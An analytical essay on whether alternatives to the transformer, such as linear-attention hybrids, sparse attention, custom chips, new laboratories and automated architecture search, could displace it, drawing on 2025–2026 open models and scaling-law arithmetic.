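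Some useful features also depend on how a transformer stores text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects the fourth token, the software deletes the keys and values from that token onward. A recurrent model has already mixed the rejected tokens into its state, so the software must either restore a saved copy of the earlier state or recompute it. Engineers can solve this problem, but they have to do so before the recurrent model can compete on cost.

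### A chip that could run only transformers

Etched took specialization furthest with Sohu, a chip it announced in 2024 that could run transformers but not convolutional networks or recurrent networks, including LSTMs. The company cited the hardware lottery as a reason for building it. It expected cheap transformer chips to mark a "point of no return", because a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on Sohu. It accepted the risk that a new architecture would make its chips "useless".

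The cost of developing chips favours architectures that are already popular. Etched put that cost at $50 million to $100 million per chip. If companies spend $10 billion on running transformers, a chip that cuts their spending by 1% saves $100 million, enough to cover its development. If they spend only $10 million on running another architecture, no saving can cover that cost. Hooker says a chip makes commercial sense only if the use it is designed for lasts more than three years, so manufacturers prefer designs with an established market.

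But Etched later changed course and made chips that support a variety of architectures, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). In June 2026, Etched announced working chips and more than $1 billion in customer contracts (*Frontier Inference Clusters*, 2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026) lists Mamba among the models already running on Etched's systems, alongside DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Etched (2026) says the first rack went to the trading firm Jane Street in July, and also mentions "non-transformer designs" running on its clusters.

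In November 2026 the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Marlowe AI, a new data-centre company, planned to use Etched chips in its first site, which could open as early as December. eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted in July that Etched had published no independent benchmark results. The chips may also run Mamba less efficiently than Llama. They run trained models, so they do little for a researcher who needs to train a new architecture.

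The change of plan still counts against the idea that hardware would soon shut out every rival architecture. The company that had bet most openly on transformers decided that its customers needed more flexibility, or at least that offering it was worth the cost.

### How much of the lead comes from hardware

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026), an independent researcher, goes further than Hooker and argues that GPU economics made the transformer "the path of least resistance rather than the principled choice". Seol draws on the brain, where areas with different functions have different structures, and on convolutional networks, which learned to recognize images from less data than later designs because their structure suited images. Seol also points out that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model all have the same structure, so they add little architectural variety.

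The measured comparisons don't fit this account well. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so any time the chip sat idle while the LSTM waited for data would not have affected their result. The LSTM still needed up to 29 times as many operations as the transformer, and poor use of the chip would make the gap in training time even larger. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, a transformer, at about 40% of its chips' peak speed. If an LSTM ran at 5%, a 29-fold gap in operations would become a 232-fold gap in time.

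Running well on the hardware isn't enough either. Convolutional networks had run well on GPUs since about 2012, and transformers still replaced them in many image and video systems. Chip designers also didn't start out with transformers in mind. When Google described its first TPU in 2017, LSTMs accounted for 29% of the neural-network work in its data centres, and the chip's main component was already a large unit for multiplying matrices. The hardware favoured any architecture built from large matrix multiplications that could process many tokens together. This family includes the transformer, Mamba-2 and the parallel form of xLSTM.

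GPUs are also programmable. Etched estimates that only 3.3% of the H100's transistors do matrix multiplication, and says most of the chip's area serves programmability. Developers can write a kernel for any operation, and a good kernel can speed up a design that seemed slow at first, as FlashAttention did for attention over long texts.

Hardware also follows demand, but slowly and only partly. In 2020 Hooker gave the example of pruning, which sets unimportant weights to zero. Chips multiplied the zeros anyway, so pruning saved little time. Nvidia's newer chips can skip them, but only when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Saphra and colleagues encourage researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, partly because this creates a market for it. But Yazdanbakhsh estimates that developing a chip takes two to three years, while machine-learning methods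 can change within weeks or months. Researchers must therefore show that a new architecture works well on chips designed for earlier architectures.

Yazdanbakhsh worries that text diffusion could be a neglected alternative. It seems a less convincing example than capsule networks, because a diffusion model can use ordinary transformer layers and processes many tokens in each round, which suits a GPU.

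Hooker's argument still holds in part, because hardware affects which architectures get a fair test. Suppose a new design needs a fifth of the transformer's operations to reach the same loss, but its first version runs at 2% of the chip's peak speed instead of the transformer's 40%. Each operation takes 20 times as long, so training takes four times as long, and a company that measures only time will drop the idea. If an engineer then wrote a kernel that raised the speed to 20% of peak, training would take 0.4 times as long as the transformer's. But companies usually pay for that work only after a design has shown promise.

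Counting operations would reveal this design's advantage before anyone wrote a kernel for it, but it can't correct for years of unequal tuning, which may have held back Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM. The transformer's lead over the rivals that researchers have tuned and scaled is therefore mostly real, and hardware largely explains why there are so few of them. Nobody knows whether a better architecture is among those left undeveloped. Small trials remain practical even for a design that runs slowly. At a twentieth of the speed, Gundlach and colleagues' three-day experiment on eight old GPUs would take two months.

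## How a new architecture could displace the transformer

Even if a new architecture does well in a small trial, developers still have to adopt it in the models people use. They could replace the transformer's parts one at a time, or a new lab could build a rival from scratch. A company could also design an architecture and a chip for each other, or have AI systems search for better architectures. Of these approaches, replacing parts has changed the leading open models most so far.

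### Hybrid models

Many hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with linear attention, which has a fixed-size memory instead of a growing store of keys and values. The simplest version adds each new value to what the memory already holds under the same key. If a text sets a meeting for 3 o'clock and later moves it to 5, the memory then holds 3 + 5 = 8. A newer version, Gated DeltaNet, looks up the old value first and adds only the difference, 2, so the memory holds 5. It also scales down everything in the memory slightly at each token, so old contents fade.

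Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, consists mostly of these layers. Its model card lists 60 layers in 15 groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. An earlier and smaller hybrid, Qwen3-Next, had done worse than an ordinary Qwen3 transformer, but it had trained on only 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for the transformer. Marie (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5* that it therefore remained unclear whether the design would scale.

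The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a cleaner comparison by training a hybrid with 48 billion parameters and an attention-only model with the same recipe. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the hybrid did better on every task they tried, needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

Moonshot's version of linear attention, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), lets each row of the memory fade at its own rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet uses one rate for a whole attention head. After 100 tokens, a row that keeps 99.9% of its contents at each token still has about 90% of them, while a row that keeps 90% at each token has almost nothing left. One head can therefore keep a name in memory while discarding the wording around it.

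In another team's test, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). If the reducible loss was 0.20, a transformer would need about 1.9 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction in loss under Liu and Gore's sixth-root rule.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 attention layers. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* estimates that the attention layers store 27 kibibytes per token, or about 29 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. If all 93 layers stored keys and values the same way, the text would take about 112 gigabytes. Moonshot claims (Kimi, 2026) that K3 uses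 compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but attributes this to changes in architecture, training and data together.

It is less certain how many attention layers a hybrid needs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training Qwen3.5, says three teams independently found a sweet spot at three linear layers per attention layer. But a 560-billion-parameter Ling model released in October 2026 has seven linear (KDA) layers per attention layer.

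Loss is a poor guide to the right ratio of linear to full attention layers in a hybrid model. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares 72 small models, covering six kinds of linear attention. Changing the ratio hardly affected their language-modelling results, but models with more full attention layers recalled details from the text much better, particularly at ratios below three to one. The kind of linear attention that worked best alone was not always the best in a hybrid.

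*What Broke & Why* also calls the linear layers the backbone of Qwen3.5, because removing them multiplied perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. But the first test removed three-quarters of the layers and the second only a quarter. Removing layers from a finished network also doesn't show how well a network trained without them would work.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

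The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved away from linear attention. Its MiniMax-Text-01, from early 2025, mixed linear and full attention, but its successor M2, released that October, used full attention in all 62 layers.

Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, gives the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The earlier hybrid and MiniMax's small trial models had matched full attention on the standard tests. At larger scale, however, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines several facts in sequence. The team developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they did not know whether it would still match in a larger model, or what other weaknesses the tests missed.

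Software was another obstacle. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding, so its memory was harder to store in low precision. It also didn't yet work well with speculative decoding or with prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when several requests begin with the same text. Sun considers these problems solvable. LMSYS (2025), a group that develops serving software, likewise describes M2's design as a pragmatic choice rather than a rejection of efficient attention.

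MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention in some of M2's layers, where each token can attend only to the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares the result with full attention.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same task in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
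| Translation into a rare language from a grammar book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Customer-service agent, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer-service agent, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid's weakness shows up mainly on long texts, so a company that tested only general knowledge and shorter texts would have missed it.

These experiments converted a partly trained transformer to sliding windows and then continued its training. Sun explains that the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early and are hard to change later. The table is therefore stronger evidence against late conversion than against hybrids trained from the start.

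Cost is one reason to try conversion first. M2 uses 9.8 billion parameters per token, so by the 6ND rule each trillion tokens of further training takes about 5.9 × 10²² operations. That would cost about $80,000 at the speed Meta recorded for Llama 3 and an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Training a rival M2 from scratch on the full 29.2 trillion tokens would cost about $2.4 million.

MiniMax's M3, released in June 2026, replaced most of M2's full attention with sparse attention less than eight months after M2. Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each new one, but unlike a sliding window, it can select them from anywhere in the text. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported a claimed 15.6-fold gain in response speed. M3 uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and its successor, released in October, uses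 it in all 60.

### The open models of late 2026

Raschka's gallery shows how far developers have changed the attention layers in some of the leading models whose designs they have published.

| Model and 2026 release | Total parameters | Layers that pass information between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA, 24 sparse attention |
| GLM-5.4, November | about 750 billion | 78 sparse attention, of which 28 run twice |
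| Tencent Hy4, November | 770 billion | 78 sparse attention |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September | 1.02 trillion | 60 sliding-window, 10 full attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2, 12 full attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April | 1.6 trillion | 61 compressed attention |

The gallery lists 29 models dated between September and 23 November 2026. All of them use some form of attention, but only two use ordinary full attention in every layer, and both have fewer than 35 billion parameters. Six contain KDA, Gated DeltaNet or Mamba layers, though several of these are modified versions of earlier models.

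An earlier count was similar. In Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, from September, 22 of 101 models have linear-attention or other recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. Raschka selected the models in the gallery, so these figures describe what developers try rather than what most people use.

Good components spread quickly between companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, has 34 layers that use Moonshot's KDA and 11 that use DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes it as the first open frontier model to combine sparse and linear attention. In November, Moonshot made a similar combination without training a new model from scratch, by converting K3's 24 attention layers to sparse attention. Sparse attention selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens, or one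 in 512 when the text has a million tokens.

Some developers have also adopted looping. GLM-5.4 runs its middle 28 layers twice, so each token passes through 106 layers although the model stores only 78. The small Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times. Looping gives these models more depth from the same parameters, but the number of repetitions is fixed, so they remain constant-depth networks in the sense of the TC⁰ theorem.

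Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are still very similar in structure to GPT-2, from 2019. The late-2026 models depart further from that design. If developers keep making such changes, they could replace most of the original transformer without any single model looking like a break with it.

### Laboratories with a different design

A new laboratory can try changes that an established one would find too disruptive, but it needs researchers, chips and a way to train and serve a network that existing software may not support. Press reports in March 2026 put the first funding round of AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's new company, at about $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent enough H100 time for about 7 × 10²⁶ operations at the speed Meta achieved, or 19 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model. This is enough money for one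 large training run, though the company also has to pay for staff and failed experiments.

AMI Labs works on world models of the kind LeCun proposed with JEPA. Since a JEPA can use transformer layers, the company could replace next-token prediction without replacing the transformer. By contrast, Jerry Tworek's Core Automation also wants a new architecture.

Pathway has published a rival to the transformer called BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters. It uses a recurrent memory to learn a puzzle's rule from the examples, then revises its answer without writing out its reasoning. The company's paper, *BDH-CQ* (2026), reports a score of 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two attempts at each, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the researchers' claims that the model costs up to 11 times less to run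 than a leading OpenAI model and that it signals the start of a "post-transformer" era.

There is little evidence for that last claim. Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles, and its paper leaves language, mathematics and larger models for later work. The Tiny Recursive Model scored higher than BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI-1 with a twentieth of the parameters, though it was trained on the examples that come with the test puzzles. To show that BDH-CQ's results come from its architecture, someone would have to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same puzzles. ARC Prize ran a similar check on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that the architecture mattered little.

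Liquid AI's history suggests that some companies trying to replace the transformer may find that a hybrid works better. Its founders started the company to develop liquid neural networks, a recurrent design from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its October 2026 model instead has 13 short convolutions, which combine neighbouring tokens, and 11 attention layers.

### Designing the network and the chip together

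So far, designers have mostly fitted new networks to existing chips. Zhang and colleagues restricted the form of KDA's memory updates so that a GPU could compute them in blocks with much less arithmetic, just as Dao and Gu had simplified Mamba for Mamba-2. A team designing the network and the chip together could also choose operations that no current chip performs well.

Designing a chip for a new architecture is risky, because the chip takes years to develop and the architecture must still be worth using when the chip is ready. Google is better placed than most companies to try this, because it designs its own AI chips and models and doesn't need an outside customer for the chip.

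Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model designed a chip in 48 hours, without human help, to run a tiny model with K3's own architecture. In simulation, the chip generates more than 8,700 tokens per second. Its memory holds 0.277 megabytes, enough for about 550,000 four-bit numbers, whereas K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The project is evidence that AI can do chip-design work, but it provides little evidence about whether a chip and model designed together could compete with a GPU running a large model.

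Kimi also claims that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels. This claim may matter more for new architectures. If AI systems can write kernels cheaply, a greater number of unusual designs will get a fair test on ordinary GPUs, and fewer will need custom chips.

### Architectures found by AI systems

In an automated search, a program generates a network design, trains a small version, scores it and uses the score to choose the next design. The method needs a reliable score and enough compute for many trials.

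Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose and revise programs. The company said that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster, and that this shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving is useful for a large model, but it came from changing how the chip performed the calculation, not from changing the network's architecture.

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu, Nan and colleagues report that ASI-Arch, a system that searches for architectures directly, ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU-hours and found 106 linear-attention designs that they call state of the art. The experiments averaged about 11 GPU-hours each, so the models had to be small.

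Such a large search will also select some designs that scored well by luck. If all 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would probably still score more than three standard deviations above the average. Retraining the winners from new random starting weights would show how much of their advantage was due to some of this luck, but only larger training runs can show whether the rest holds at scale.

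Earlier automated searches had mixed results. The Evolved Transformer lost its small lead as Tay and colleagues made the models larger. Primer, which So and colleagues at Google found in 2021, has lasted better. They reported that at 500 million parameters it needed a quarter of the original architecture's training compute. Its two main changes were squaring the output of a simple activation function and adding short convolutions after the queries, keys and values. Several of the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery also have short convolutions, though their designers may not have got the idea from Primer. Automated search can therefore also supply parts for a gradual replacement.

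### A better design that loses the pilot

Whatever route a new architecture takes to displace the transformer, it must first do well in small trials, which can rank designs in the wrong order. Suppose design A has a reducible loss of 1.00 × c^(−0.15) and design B has 1.10 × c^(−0.17), where c is compute as a multiple of the amount used in the trial. A has the lower loss in the trial, but B has the lower loss once compute exceeds about 117 times that amount.

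| Compute relative to the pilot | Reducible loss of A | Reducible loss of B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 10% worse |
| 10 | 0.708 | 0.744 | 5% worse |
| 117 | 0.489 | 0.489 | equal |
| 1,000 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 4% better |
| 1,000,000 | 0.126 | 0.105 | 17% better |

The curves cross where c^0.02 = 1.10, which gives c = 1.10^50, or about 117. At a million times the pilot's compute, A would need 3.3 times as much compute as B to reach the same loss. A laboratory that kept only the winners of its pilots would discard B before it could discover this advantage.

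The cost of finding out depends on the size of the pilot. With a pilot of 10¹⁸ operations, a training run at the crossing point would take a single H100 less than four days and cost about $160. With a pilot of 10²³ operations, the run would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $16 million. A university can pay for the first run, but only a large company or a well-funded start-up can afford the second, especially if there are dozens of candidates to test and most never overtake A.

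If researchers can measure the slopes, they can estimate the crossing point without training models at that scale. In runs at 1, 3, 10 and 30 times the pilot's compute, B would trail A by 10%, 8%, 5% and 3%. But a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate. B would overtake A at 45 times the pilot's compute if its exponent were 0.175, and at 575 times if it were 0.165.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* shows roughly what academic groups can test. By the 6ND rule, training all 72 models took about 3 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $40,000 at the same prices. Each larger model took 19 times as much compute as each smaller one. With 19 times the pilot's compute, design B would still be almost 4% behind.

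MiniMax had the opposite problem. Its hybrids looked as good as full attention in small trials but were worse at scale. A fault can also appear only in later training. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a version without position encoding that performed about the same as the standard one in pre-training. After post-training, it was much more likely to keep writing without finishing its answer. A developer may therefore have to take a new design through every stage of training before trusting it, which costs much more than comparing losses.

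### The transition of 2017

The transformer's history includes both gradual and abrupt change. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network. The leading translation systems before the transformer were hybrids of this kind, including the one Google Translate adopted in 2016, which combined attention with recurrent LSTM layers. In June 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the recurrent layers.

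The transformer ran well on ordinary GPUs, so it needed no new chip. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018, Google published BERT that October, and Google Search was using BERT a year later. Products that already worked well changed more slowly. In 2020 Google Translate used a transformer to read the source sentence but kept a recurrent network to write the translation, partly because the recurrent network was faster at inference.

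A new architecture would now have to compete with much larger models than the transformer did in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, estimated that its larger model took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. The largest Llama 3 model took about 1.7 million times as many. A small team can still discover a better architecture, but it can no longer show that it beats the best models by training on eight chips for half a week, as the 2017 paper did. Companies also have more software and trained staff committed to the present design than they did in 2017.

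This makes gradual replacement more likely than a repeat of 2017. A hybrid can use much of the existing software, and a developer who finds a weakness can put some attention layers back. Gradual change could also make an abrupt change easier. Moonshot has published its KDA kernels and written KDA prefix caching for vLLM, a widely used serving program, which removes one of the obstacles MiniMax described. A network made entirely of such layers would now be much easier to run than in 2024. But no company in Raschka's gallery has released one at the scale of K3. Researchers also measured losses in recall in small hybrids, which is a reason to doubt that such a network would work as well.

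The following observations would help to show which route is succeeding.

| Route | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing parts | Hybrids match attention-only models in large, controlled comparisons, with fewer attention layers in each generation | Developers return to attention after finding weaknesses at scale |
| A new laboratory | Outside groups confirm that its network beats a well-tuned transformer on ordinary text, by a margin that grows with compute | Its models need more and more attention layers as they grow |
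| Joint design of network and chip | A manufactured chip and its network deliver the same quality at a lower total cost than a transformer on GPUs | A good GPU kernel recovers most of the saving |
| Automated search | A network chosen in small trials keeps its lead at hundreds of times the compute when another group trains it | The lead disappears in larger runs, as the Evolved Transformer's did |
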